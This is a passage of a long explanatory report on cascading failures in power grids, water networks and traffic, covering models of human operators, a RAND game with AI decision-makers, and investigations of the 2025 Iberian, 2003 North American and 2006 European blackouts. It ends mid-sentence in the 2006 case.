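The best level of connection for one network differs from the best level for the whole system. As links were added between two networks, the largest cascades across both grew, even though each network's own large cascades became rarer. The best level also differed between unequal networks. In one simulation, the network with less capacity did best with links at about 5% of its nodes, and the one with more capacity did best at about 30%. A reviewer who works for one utility could therefore approve a new connection on sound local evidence and still increase the risk to the whole system.

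Brummitt and colleagues tested their approach on the layouts of two connected grids in the south-eastern United States, but sand does not follow the laws of electricity. Korkali and colleagues simulated the flows themselves, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. They paired it with a communication network and varied the share of grid nodes connected to it. Through those connections, a control centre could measure overloads and order cuts in demand or generation. The simulation compared three versions:

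| Version | What happens to communications when power fails | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Batteries keep them working | Fewer large blackouts |
| Non-ideal | A node may fail, with a chance equal to the share of local demand cut off | Fewer large blackouts |
| Vulnerable | As above, and a failed communication node also shuts down generation and demand at its grid node | More large blackouts |

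In each case, 5% of the grid's nodes failed at random at the start. Full connection was best in the first two versions, unlike in Brummitt's model, where an intermediate level was best. In the third, having no connection was best, as in Buldyrev's model. Korkali and colleagues regard this vulnerable third version as unrealistic, since engineers try to avoid such an arrangement. They recommend reliable backup power for communications and, by the same reasoning, batteries for traffic signals on important roads.

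Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also found that control could compensate for interdependence. Their program first identifies failures that are unavoidable because a node has physically lost its connection. It then redistributes power so that the remaining communication equipment stays on and no line overloads. In many scenarios, this saved nearly as much as possible.

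These results are favourable to automation, but they depend on the generous assumption that the program has accurate measurements and responds ideally. They show how much a correct action helps if it arrives in time. In Korkali's model, the control centre acts once per simulated minute, and lines disconnect only after a delay that depends on their overload. Both timings matter because a faster cascade could finish before the control centre's first instruction.

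### Why the speed of a change matters

In an N-1 test, engineers usually calculate the steady-state flows before a line fails and after the grid has settled, and the grid passes if the later flows are within limits. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*, examined the seconds between these two states.

They treated each power station or group of consumers as a rotating machine. Its motion follows the swing equation:

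I dω/dt = P − γω + Σ K sin(θ′ − θ).

Here θ is the machine's angle, ω is its speed minus the grid's normal speed, I is its inertia and P is the power it produces (or consumes, if negative). The term γω damps the motion. The sum is the power arriving from neighbouring machines, each with its own angle θ′, and K is the most power that the line between two machines can carry. A machine speeds up when it receives more power than it passes on, and its changing angle alters the flow on every line attached to it.

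When a line fails, the machines swing past their new positions and back again, like a weight on a spring, and the flows swing with them. Schäfer and colleagues estimate the highest flow on a surviving line as

peak flow ≈ old flow + 2 × (new flow − old flow).

For example, the flow on a line with a 60 MW limit might rise from 40 MW to a peak of about 70 MW, then settle at 55 MW. The line would pass the steady-state test even though its flow exceeded the limit before settling.

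In a simulated grid with five nodes and seven lines, a brief overload was enough to cause a total collapse. After one line failed, every remaining line would have settled within its limit, but about a second later one of them briefly exceeded its limit and disconnected, and the resulting cascade broke up the entire grid. On a simplified version of the Spanish grid, with 98 nodes and 175 lines running close to their limits, the failure of one line affected six on average, whereas the static method predicted only one further failure. The effect varied widely with the starting line, from no further failures to 14 within seven seconds.

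The cascades ended after roughly 10 to 20 seconds, before Korkali's control centre would have acted even once, so any useful review has to happen beforehand. With Schäfer and colleagues' formula, planners can do this by calculating the settled flows for the loss of each line and flagging any case where the estimated peak is too high. The Spanish grid requires 176 calculations, including one for the intact grid. The method identified dangerous lines more reliably than the alternatives Schäfer and colleagues tested. The simplest alternative, looking for the most heavily loaded lines, came second.

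Cheaper grids had larger cascades in these simulations. *Dynamical modelling of cascading failures in the Turkish power grid* (Schäfer and Yalcin, 2019) applied the method to an approximate map of Turkey's network, whose western half collapsed in about ten seconds in 2015. When all 174 lines had the same generous capacity and disconnected at 70% of their theoretical maximum, the largest cascade took out about five lines. When each line's capacity was instead matched to its normal flow, as an owner might do to save money, many single failures took out 75 lines or more at the same 70% limit. This gives some support to Wolf's idea that budget decisions can tighten coupling, though the result comes from a simulation.

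Both studies probably exaggerate the danger in one respect. The simulated lines disconnect as soon as their flow exceeds the limit, but a real line takes minutes to overheat, and a one-second peak would hardly warm it. The results apply best where a relay reacts to the peak itself. The models also hold voltages constant and leave out load shedding and the shutdown of power stations, although Schäfer and colleagues obtained similar results when they let voltages vary.

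Huang, Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Small disturbances can trigger cascading failures in power grids*, describe cascades that spread too fast for a grid's protective equipment to catch. They begin in a grid that is already unstable, where any small disturbance grows. Huang and colleagues found them destructive but rare, and these cascades are weaker evidence about a grid in normal operation.

Much of the overshoot occurs because the change is sudden. A weight released suddenly on a spring stretches it about twice as far as the same weight lowered gently. Similarly, an operator or program that plans to disconnect a line can first reduce the line's flow by adjusting power stations over several minutes. Little power then has to move when the switch opens, and the grid hardly swings. The final arrangement of the grid is the same whether the change is sudden or gradual, so a reviewer who approves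 only that arrangement has not checked the transition, which is the most dangerous part of the plan.

### Water hammer

Water pipes provide a simpler example. If a valve closes suddenly, the water behind it has to stop, and its momentum produces a pressure wave that travels back along the pipe. Engineers call this water hammer. The equation for the added pressure bears the name of the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowsky:

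ΔP = ρaΔv.

Here ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the water's speed. If the density is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and the wave speed is 1,000 metres per second, stopping a flow of 1 metre per second raises the pressure by 1,000,000 pascals, or about 10 bar. The normal pressure in a city main is only a few bar, so the surge can burst a weak pipe or joint.

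The full surge occurs if the valve closes within 2L/a, the time the wave takes to travel the length of the pipe, L, and return. That is 2 seconds for a 1-kilometre pipe and 20 seconds for a 10-kilometre pipe. A slower closure produces a smaller surge because the returning wave relieves the pressure. If the flow in the 1-kilometre pipe falls steadily to zero over 20 seconds, the added pressure is about 1 bar instead of 10.

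When a pump stops abruptly, the pressure on its downstream side drops first. A power failure can damage a water network this way within seconds, long before the reservoirs run low.

Human approval offers little protection here if the reviewer sees only which valve will close, because closing the right valve too fast can still be disastrous. A speed limit built into the valve or its controller applies to every closure without anyone's attention. People still have to choose the limit, and a speed that is safe for a short pipe may be too fast for a long one.

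### How gridlock spreads

Failures spread more slowly through road traffic, as queues fill the available road space. A minimal model of gridlock consists of four one-way streets around a city block, with many drivers turning from each street into the next. Suppose each street holds 14 cars and 12 arrive every minute. A breakdown at the end of the first street lets only five cars leave per minute, so the queue grows by seven cars a minute and fills the street in two minutes.

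The queue now reaches back into the junction behind it. Drivers on the previous street who want to turn can't, and they hold up everyone behind them. If each street fills at the same rate, all four are full after eight minutes. The first queue is then waiting for space in the second street, the second for space in the third, the third for space in the fourth, and the fourth for space in the first. Towing away the broken-down car no longer helps, because no queue can move until another one does.

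Eight minutes is enough time for an operator in a traffic control centre to act. At first, the operator can easily prevent the jam by holding cars at red lights outside the block until the streets have room. After the loop closes, somebody has to back cars out or divert them. An automatic signal could also prevent the jam if it measured the space ahead. A signal that measures only queues might give the longest queue more green time and send cars into a street that is already full.

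Failure also spreads steadily in larger models. Valdez and colleagues describe overload models on flat networks in which failure moves outward at a nearly constant speed, and faster when components have less spare capacity. They report that models of traffic jams behave similarly. Traffic is easier to supervise than power because a jam usually grows from a place the operator can see.

### What is missing from the models

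None of these models contains an operator who notices an alarm, interprets it and decides what to do. The nearest equivalent is the control centre in Korkali's model, which leaves out hesitation, misread displays and doubts about measurements. A model without an operator can show how much time is available and what a correct action would achieve, but not how often people would take that action in time. Other researchers have built models that include such an operator.

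Nakarmi and colleagues list human error among the events that trigger cascades, along with storms, trees and faulty software, and they include mistakes in operation and maintenance among the causes of later failures. In most of the simulations, the first failure is a line or node that the researcher removes. This makes an operator's wrong switching order indistinguishable from a lightning strike, even though review before action might have prevented the wrong order but not the strike.

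The simulated equipment is also usually too reliable. A line disconnects when its load exceeds the limit and stays connected otherwise. This leaves out incorrect relay settings and false readings, which can combine to cause what Perrow calls a system accident. Researchers can add such faults to a model, but only those that someone has thought of.

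## Models that include a human operator

An operator can prevent a failure only by acting before it happens, so a model that includes one has to specify how long the operator takes to act and how often they make mistakes. Some researchers leave operators out on purpose. *Statistical Classification of Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2010), for example, covers only intervals shorter than the minutes operators need to adjust power stations and shed load. Models of the slower stages need an operator, and their results depend heavily on what the modellers assume about the operator.

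### The time budget

Human review can prevent the next failure only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to approve + time to act < time to the next failure.

Suppose a line can carry an overload for ten minutes before it trips. The operator notices the alarm after one minute, takes four to work out the cause and two to approve a remedy, and the power stations need another two to change their output. The total is nine minutes, so the line stays in service. If the stations need five minutes, the total is 12 and the line trips. The operator could still prevent this by shedding load, which takes seconds but leaves some customers without power.

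Approval accounts for only two of the nine minutes. The utility could save more time by giving operators a display that made the cause of the overload obvious. Software that also proposed a remedy might save most of the first five minutes, but the operator would then be judging an analysis they had not done themselves.

An operator who takes nine minutes on average can still often respond too late. For example, if response times are spread evenly between five and 13 minutes, three out of eight responses come too late.

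The ten minutes depend on how heavily the line is loaded. Anghel, Werley and Motter, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, calculate the time from the line's temperature. If the temperature had settled before the overload began, their formula amounts to

t = τ ln[(r² − s²)/(r² − 1)].

Here s is the line's load before the change and r is its load after, both as a share of the line's rating, and τ measures how slowly the line heats up. With a τ of 16.7 minutes, a line whose load jumps from 80% to 120% of its rating lasts ten minutes. It would last about 17 minutes if the load jumped to 110%, and about four if it jumped to 150%.

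The next budget can be far shorter than the first. In the example of three lines sharing a load, if a neighbouring line trips after eight minutes and the load on this line doubles to 240%, it lasts only about 12 more seconds, partly because it is already hot. Imai, Novosel and colleagues note that operators in a fast-moving disturbance have to coordinate with neighbouring operators and check the ratings and status of equipment before they can correct anything, and conclude that automated action is generally the most effective response. A prepared operator can, however, use the ten-minute budget.

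### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

The time budget assumes that someone is free to look at the problem. Suppose 20 reviewers each clear one request a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute, half the reviewers are idle. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour.

The reviewers start missing deadlines well before that. Five minutes into the surge, a new request already waits ten minutes, so any later request about a line that tolerates ten minutes will be answered too late. If the surge ends after fifteen minutes and requests fall back to ten a minute, the reviewers need another hour to clear the backlog.

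On an ordinary day, requests mostly have unrelated causes and arrive at different times. In a cascade, one failure shifts load onto many lines, and each overloaded line may produce an alarm and a proposed remedy. Requests therefore increase as the time to deal with each one shrinks. A power cut can also set off requests in other systems, as it did when robotaxis in San Francisco overwhelmed the people who assisted them remotely. A proposed remedy may also be out of date by the time an operator reviews it, because the flows on the grid have changed since the software calculated the remedy.

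Covering the surge would take 60 reviewers, 50 of whom would normally have nothing to do. Reviewing urgent requests first, or making one decision for all the requests that share a cause, would be cheaper. The system also needs a safe default for requests that nobody has reached, since the default applies to most requests when the queue is long.

### An operator who can miss an overload

Anghel and colleagues put an imperfect operator into a simulated grid with 100 nodes, 133 lines and about 2,000 MW of demand. Lines fail at random, and each failure may overload others. The operator responds to an overload in one of three ways, each with a fixed probability:

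- switch the line off, which protects it from damage but moves its load elsewhere;
- misjudge the line's condition and do nothing, so that it overheats, fails and needs repair;
- adjust the power stations and, if necessary, shed load until the overload is gone.

For the third response, a program finds the remedy with the lowest total penalty, where a megawatt of lost demand counts 100 times as much as a megawatt of changed generation.

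In a worked example, Anghel and colleagues compared three responses to the simultaneous failure of four high-voltage lines, which overloads four others, two by about 20% and two by 8%. The last column shows the lost demand multiplied by the duration.

| Response | Demand lost | Duration | Energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 974 MW | 21.3 hours | about 20,700 MWh |
| Shed load at once | 108 MW | 25 hours | 2,700 MWh |
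| Shed load and adjust power stations | 73 MW | 25 hours | about 1,800 MWh |

If the operator does nothing, the first two overloaded lines disconnect after 3.6 hours. Another disconnects 12 minutes later, another 24 minutes after that, and the last about two minutes later, which blacks out the south-east of the grid. These lines heat up much more slowly than the one in the ten-minute example, and 3.6 hours is long enough for several people to check the remedy. But the operator has to cut off 73 MW of customers while the overloads still look mild, because waiting until the danger is obvious would use up most of the time.

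Anghel and colleagues then tested how large an overload the operator should tolerate by varying the limit that the remedy had to enforce, from 90% of each line's rating to levels above 100%. The best limit was 100%, which left an average of 0.35 MW of demand unserved over the whole simulation. At 90%, the average was 10.7 MW, about 30 times as much, presumably because the operator was cutting off customers to relieve lines that were in no danger. Limits above 100% left at least five times as much demand unserved as the best limit.

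This experiment provides little evidence about human error, because the operator in it always chose the third response. An operator who never misses an overload and always finds the cheapest remedy is more like a computer program than a person. The failure rate was also not based on utility records, so the differences may not be the same size on a real grid. The result does suggest that too much caution can be as damaging as too much risk, which matters when refusing is the safest choice for a reviewer's career.

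The simulated operator also decides when to reconnect lines. Some lines overheated again shortly after reconnection because other parts of the grid were still out of service. Approving a reconnection quickly can therefore be a mistake even when the line itself is in good repair.

*The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution Systems* (Bessani and colleagues, 2016) models the restoration of local distribution networks. An operator's delay there adds directly to the length of the outage, so every minute saved shortens it. The benefit of speed is less consistent during a cascade, when saving a minute may prevent a blackout if the operator would have been a minute late, but makes no difference if the operator was already in time.

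### Errors that multiply as the cascade grows

In Anghel's model, the chance of a mistake stays the same as the situation worsens. *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids During Cascading Failures* (Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which that chance changes, developed using blackout records and interviews with operators. The error rates come from SPAR-H, a method published by the American nuclear regulator. SPAR-H starts with a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis, or a 0.1% chance of a wrong action, and multiplies that chance for conditions such as stress and lack of time. Having only the minimum time required multiplies it by ten, and extreme stress multiplies it by five.

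Wang and colleagues applied this to a standard test grid with 186 lines. The operator's situation has four levels, which depend mainly on how many lines have failed, although losing one very large line is enough to reach level 3. The last two columns of the table come from the method's multipliers and from weights that Wang and colleagues chose for the effect of errors at each level. Both columns are for errors of diagnosis.

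| Level | Lines failed | Time available | Stress | Chance of error | Reduction in the chance that the cascade stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Extra | Normal | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 6 to 10 | Normal | High | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 11 to 50 | Bare minimum | Extreme | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | More than 50 | Too little | Irrelevant | 100% | None |

At level 4 the operator always fails, but Wang and colleagues assume that it no longer matters because the large blackout has already happened.

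After each failure, the cascade either stops or continues to another line. If it has a 40% chance of stopping each time when the operator makes no mistakes, an average of 1.5 more lines fail. If operator error reduces that chance by 75%, to 10%, the average rises to nine. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the starting error rate. With the lower rate for errors of action, level 3 reduces the chance of stopping by only 7.5%.

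Wang and colleagues started each cascade with two failed lines and examined how the probability of a blackout fell with its size. In one setting, demand was 75% of generating capacity, lines could trip at 70% of their nominal capacity, and operators could not shed 30% of the demand. With a perfect operator, the probability fell exponentially, so very large blackouts were extremely unlikely. With human error, it fell much more slowly, with a power-law tail, which makes large blackouts a serious risk.

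The operator mattered less in more extreme conditions. When demand rose to 90% of generating capacity, the power-law tail appeared even with a perfect operator. When lines tripped only at 90% of capacity and operators could shed nearly all demand, the tail did not appear at any loading level tested, even with human error. Wang and colleagues also found that allowing more load shedding could make up for operators' mistakes. This fits Perrow's emphasis on coupling, since slack in the grid keeps errors from spreading.

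Wang and colleagues assumed that people perform badly under pressure and modeled how much damage the resulting errors could do if the assumption is right, so the model is not evidence for the assumption itself. They also compared a fallible operator only with a perfect one, so the results can't show whether the grid would be safer with no operator.

SPAR-H also has multipliers for factors a utility can change. Low experience multiplies the chance of error by ten, while high experience halves it. A missing or misleading display multiplies it by 50. The multipliers for stress are all smaller, as are those for time pressure, except when there is too little time to succeed at all. Adding such a display to the conditions at level 3 raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 50% to about 96%. SPAR-H would therefore have given a high chance of error at Three Mile Island, where a light suggested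 that the open valve was shut.

In *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids* (2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Shuvro, Das and colleagues make operator error depend on training and experience as well as on the state of the grid. They assume that the chance of error never falls as more lines fail. This is a reasonable way to model stress, but it leaves out the possibility that a large disturbance makes the problem easier to recognise, since an operator who ignores one alarm may take ten seriously.

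### A fallible operator compared with none

Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024) designed a more useful comparison. On two standard test grids, they estimated the risk of losing supply with no manual action, with perfect manual action and with imperfect manual action. Wang's model lacks the first case. Their imperfect operators can act too late or take an action that makes matters worse.

The worked case from Anghel and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often an operator would have to be right to do better than no operator. The best action in that case saves about 900 MW compared with doing nothing. If every wrong action blacked out the whole grid, it would lose about 1,000 MW more than doing nothing. The operator would still be better than no operator if right actions outnumbered wrong ones by about 14%. Missed overloads would not change this estimate, because an operator who misses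 one does no worse than having no operator. But if software could take the right action without an operator, every missed overload would be a reason not to keep the operator.

In a second paper, Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) separate errors of diagnosis from errors of action and test how much the estimated risk changes with the assumed rate of operator failure. An approval step can catch a wrong action more easily than a wrong diagnosis that the reviewer shares.

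Both papers concern the slow phase, when timely action can still halt the cascade. Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, in *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, also place the operator's ineffective response in the early stages of a disturbance.

### Many operators, some of them with AI

All of these models treat the grid's operators as a single decision-maker. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, simulates many decision-makers, some with AI and some without. It adapts an existing game with two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce. Load aggregators buy power on behalf of consumers and choose how much to take. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, but all of them are penalised when supply and demand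 do not match.

The players move one at a time. At each turn, some lose their connection to the network and cannot change anything. The game then picks a player at random, and if that player is connected, it chooses a new level of output or consumption. The probability of choosing option a is

Pr(a) = e^(T·u(a)) / Σ e^(T·u(a′)),

where u(a) is the payoff from that option and the sum covers all the options available. A high T makes the player choose the best option nearly every time, while a low T makes the choice more random.

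Tapia and colleagues gave the AI players one of four advantages at a time: considering every possible option instead of only those close to their current one, moving more often, losing their connection half as often, or choosing the best option more reliably. For each advantage, the researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at several levels of adoption, from one AI player of each type to 12.

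The outcome measured was social welfare, which combines the benefits of using electricity, the cost of generating it and the penalty for imbalance. Welfare declined only with the wider choice of options. With few AI players, welfare rose slowly and stayed near its maximum, which was close to zero on the game's scale. With more AI players, it rose faster, but a growing number of simulations fell to a much worse equilibrium at about −4.5 million and stayed there.

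The wider choice was dangerous because players sometimes choose badly. Suppose T is 1, the best option has a payoff of 0 and all the others have payoffs of −10. A player with ten bad options picks one about once in 2,200 turns, while a player with 1,000 picks one about once in 23. In the RAND game, the wider range also included much larger changes in output or consumption. Other players could rarely compensate for a large mistake, because only one moved at a time and each had its own limits. Players without AI could make only small mistakes, which the next few moves could correct.

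In the working paper, Tapia and colleagues describe the operators without AI as a buffer that slowed the decline, whereas RAND's article for general readers emphasises that these operators struggled to respond. They helped because their moves were small, which does not require a human. When the researchers restricted the AI players to small moves as well, welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than the bad equilibrium but well below the roughly −15,000 reached with few unrestricted AI players. Limiting the size of each change therefore made the system more stable but somewhat reduced performance.

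Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI out of critical positions. Their simulation provides more direct evidence for limiting what AI players can do than for oversight, because nobody in the game can approve or veto another player's move. The researchers suggest that a central authority might restore performance by coordinating several players at once. Real grids often have a central operator with some of that power, so the game may exaggerate how hard it is to recover from a mistake.

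The game also has no lines that can overload and trip, and a fall in welfare is not equivalent to a blackout. The slide to the bad equilibrium may not be specific to AI. When the researchers reran the original game, in which every player had the full range of options, they found a bad equilibrium similar to the published one. They also found a maximum near zero, which the original study did not, but simulations that fell away from it usually ended at the bad equilibrium. The researchers caution that another algorithm might behave differently.

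## Blackout investigations: when operators helped, failed or were too slow

Investigators can reconstruct what operators did from control-room logs, recorded telephone calls and grid measurements, whereas modellers have to assume how operators behave. Official investigations of six disturbances between 2003 and 2025 found that some operators started a cascade, some missed a good chance to stop one, and others had almost no chance to stop one. Automatic equipment also did harm in these events, but in one it contained most of the damage.

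### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on a Monday. More than 50 million people had no electricity, some for 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel concluded that this was Europe's first blackout from a cascade of excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

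Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of electrical equipment without doing any useful work. Where equipment produces more reactive power than its surroundings absorb, the voltage rises. A transmission line does both, and its net production is roughly

BV² − 3XI²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X depend on the line's length and construction. A typical 100-kilometre line at 400 kV produces about 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). If it carries 1,000 amperes, it also absorbs about 90 Mvar, but at 500 amperes it absorbs only about 22. Halving the current therefore turns the line from a net absorber of 30 Mvar into a net producer of 38. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, so losing a power station can raise the voltage by taking current off the lines.

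A shunt reactor is a coil that operators connect between the grid and the ground to absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. It is either on or off, so it can't adjust to a changing voltage the way a power station's generator can. In Spain, operators switched these reactors manually.

In the half hour before the blackout, the control rooms were dealing with power oscillations between regions of the grid, first from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes how Spanish and French operators responded by reducing Spain's exports, reconnecting lines in the south of Spain and changing the settings of a direct-current link to France. These steps followed a protocol the two operators had agreed in advance, and they damped the oscillations. They also raised the voltage, because lower exports reduced the load on the lines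 and every reconnected line produced reactive power.

The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so operators had also disconnected reactors. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. Control rooms typically have software that checks every five to fifteen minutes whether the grid could survive another failure. With so many changes between checks, its results may be out of date. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

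By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the 400 kV grid had settled below 420 kV, the usual upper limit in Europe. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
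| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The first reduction mattered because most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. According to EPRI's account of the rules, this proportion could reach about 20%, so a reduction of 500 MW could remove up to 100 Mvar of absorption, which is comparable to switching off a large shunt reactor. Spain had no general limit on how fast plants could move to a new set-point (the output level they were told to produce), so some changed their output almost instantly. A change in the market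 price was enough to make many plants change output at the same time. Limiting the speed of these changes would have reduced the danger without anyone having to approve them.

Small solar installations added to the problem, and some disconnected because of the high voltage. Each disconnection removed more absorption of reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose and disconnected the next plants. Some plants disconnected too early because their protective equipment was set below the voltage they were supposed to withstand. Others had hardly any margin even if they complied, because Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV and some plants had to stay connected only up to that level.

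Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the cascade. It disconnects customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting them further reduced the current on the lines, which EPRI suggests may have raised the voltage even more. An operator who ordered more load shedding, the standard remedy, could therefore have made the blackout worse.

### Could the Spanish operators have prevented it?

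At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes time. The first trip came 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, the second 19 seconds later and the third about one second after that. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. In simulations, larger reserves of reactive power prevented the cascade, so the unused reactors might have helped, but the simulations do not show how many of them an automatic system would have connected in the first minute.

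Operators had more time earlier in the day. Voltages had started to vary unusually at 10:30, when some large consumers disconnected because of high voltage. EPRI observes that the operators kept switching reactors instead of moving the grid into a safer state, for example by starting hydroelectric stations that could regulate the voltage. In recorded calls, they discussed the lack of such stations in the south and said the market's practice of using the cheapest plants first was an obstacle to bringing in more. One power station had become unavailable the previous evening, and nobody had replaced it.

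EPRI did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, two generating companies with an interest in who is blamed, and used the panel's preliminary findings rather than its final report. Its account of the calls is evidence that the operators knew of a weakness, but not that they could have foreseen a kind of blackout Europe had never had. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its reactors had worked correctly and could not replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were obliged to provide. The panel partly supported this defence, finding that several conventional power stations had met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* says this shortfall may have been critical.

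The large electricity companies and Red Eléctrica still disagree about what caused the blackout. Marina Serrano, who heads the companies' association, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Beatriz Corredor, who chairs Red Eléctrica's parent company, said there would have been no blackout if everyone had met their obligations, according to Información's *Red Eléctrica defiende mantener la ‘operación reforzada’ un año después del apagón* (2026). The Spanish regulator has opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for an alleged "very serious" infringement. ENTSO-E's panel assigned no liability and identified no single cause.

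The operators followed a procedure that solved the problem they could see, the oscillations, but did not account for its effect on another problem. This fits Perrow's prediction that investigators would find people who followed their procedures and made matters worse. It does not show that the operators should have done nothing, because untreated oscillations can also break up a grid.

### What the panel recommended

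Most of the panel's recommendations on voltage would have equipment make the fast decisions. Renewable plants should respond to the voltage itself and change their output more smoothly. Grid operators should keep enough reactive power in reserve and be able to see how much they have. They should check that protective equipment does not disconnect generators too early, and update their emergency schemes to handle fast voltage changes. The panel asked Spain to adopt the European range of 380 to 420 kV, which would leave more room between normal operation and disconnection.

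Accounts of the recommendation on shunt reactors differ. According to Power Magazine, grid operators should control them automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder proposal to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. EPRI notes that the French grid operator already switches about half of its reactors and capacitors (which raise the voltage) automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted seven seconds, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. They helped to prevent a collapse, and no customers lost power. A badly designed scheme can switch too often or push the voltage too far, so engineers must choose the settings carefully.

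Spain first responded with more conventional generation. Red Eléctrica runs more gas-fired stations to steady the voltage, which it calls reinforced operation. Red Eléctrica put the extra cost at €666 million by the end of March 2026, while a study for the electricity companies put it at €1.1 billion. Renewable plants are gradually taking over some of this work. By the end of October 2026, 15 GW of renewable capacity could provide voltage control, about 46% of what might eventually be able to (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). The energy ministry, MITECO, has also announced a €615 million change to the grid plan, partly to control voltage and damp oscillations while relying less on gas.

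The extra generation and equipment give operators a larger margin before trouble starts, and the automatic controls act once it has started. None of these measures requires a person to approve each voltage adjustment.

### North America, 14 August 2003

Operators had much more time in the North American blackout of 2003, which cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

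Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The operators did not know, and took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Computer staff noticed that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

Three high-voltage lines then failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads, so none was overloaded, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. A model in which lines fail only above their limits would not have predicted any of these failures. As power moved to the remaining lines, smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron overloaded and began to fail.

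People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed the trouble. A neighbouring utility telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and later calls came from other control rooms, a power station and customers. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarms and were slow to believe the callers. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, should have provided a second check, but its own analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. After fixing one fault, an engineer had forgotten to turn the software's automatic runs back on.

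According to the task force's simulations, cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 2.4% of what the blackout eventually disconnected. After the third line failed, the operators had 24 minutes to do this before the next critical line, Sammis–Star, failed too, but nobody gave the order. FirstEnergy also had no automatic scheme in the area to cut demand when the voltage fell. Such a scheme measures the voltage locally and would not have needed the alarm software.

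At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line because heavy current and low voltage together met its criteria for a short circuit, although there wasn't one. Similar relays then disconnected other lines, and power surged along other paths around the Great Lakes. By 16:13 the cascade was practically over. Automatic load shedding helped a few electrical islands keep supplying some of their customers, but people played no useful part in those last minutes.

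The task force blamed poor understanding of the grid and its condition at the time, untrimmed trees and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. FirstEnergy's operators failed at the first step, noticing the problem, so they never used the time they had. The case is good evidence that human review can fail even when a blackout begins with a long, slow phase. It is also the clearest example of what a reviewer with working alarms might have achieved.

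### Europe, 4 November 2006

In 2006, operators set off the cascade themselves after consulting one another. The German grid operator E.ON Netz planned to switch off a double power line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass safely beneath it. The shipyard asked to bring the passage forward by three hours, and E.ON agreed but told its neighbours late. According to the final report of UCTE (2007), the association that then coordinated the continental grid, E.ON's staff relied on experience and did not calculate whether the grid could survive another failure once the line was off. Shortly before switching it off, they telephoned the neighbouring operators, RWE and the Dutch company TenneT, and both agreed to go ahead.

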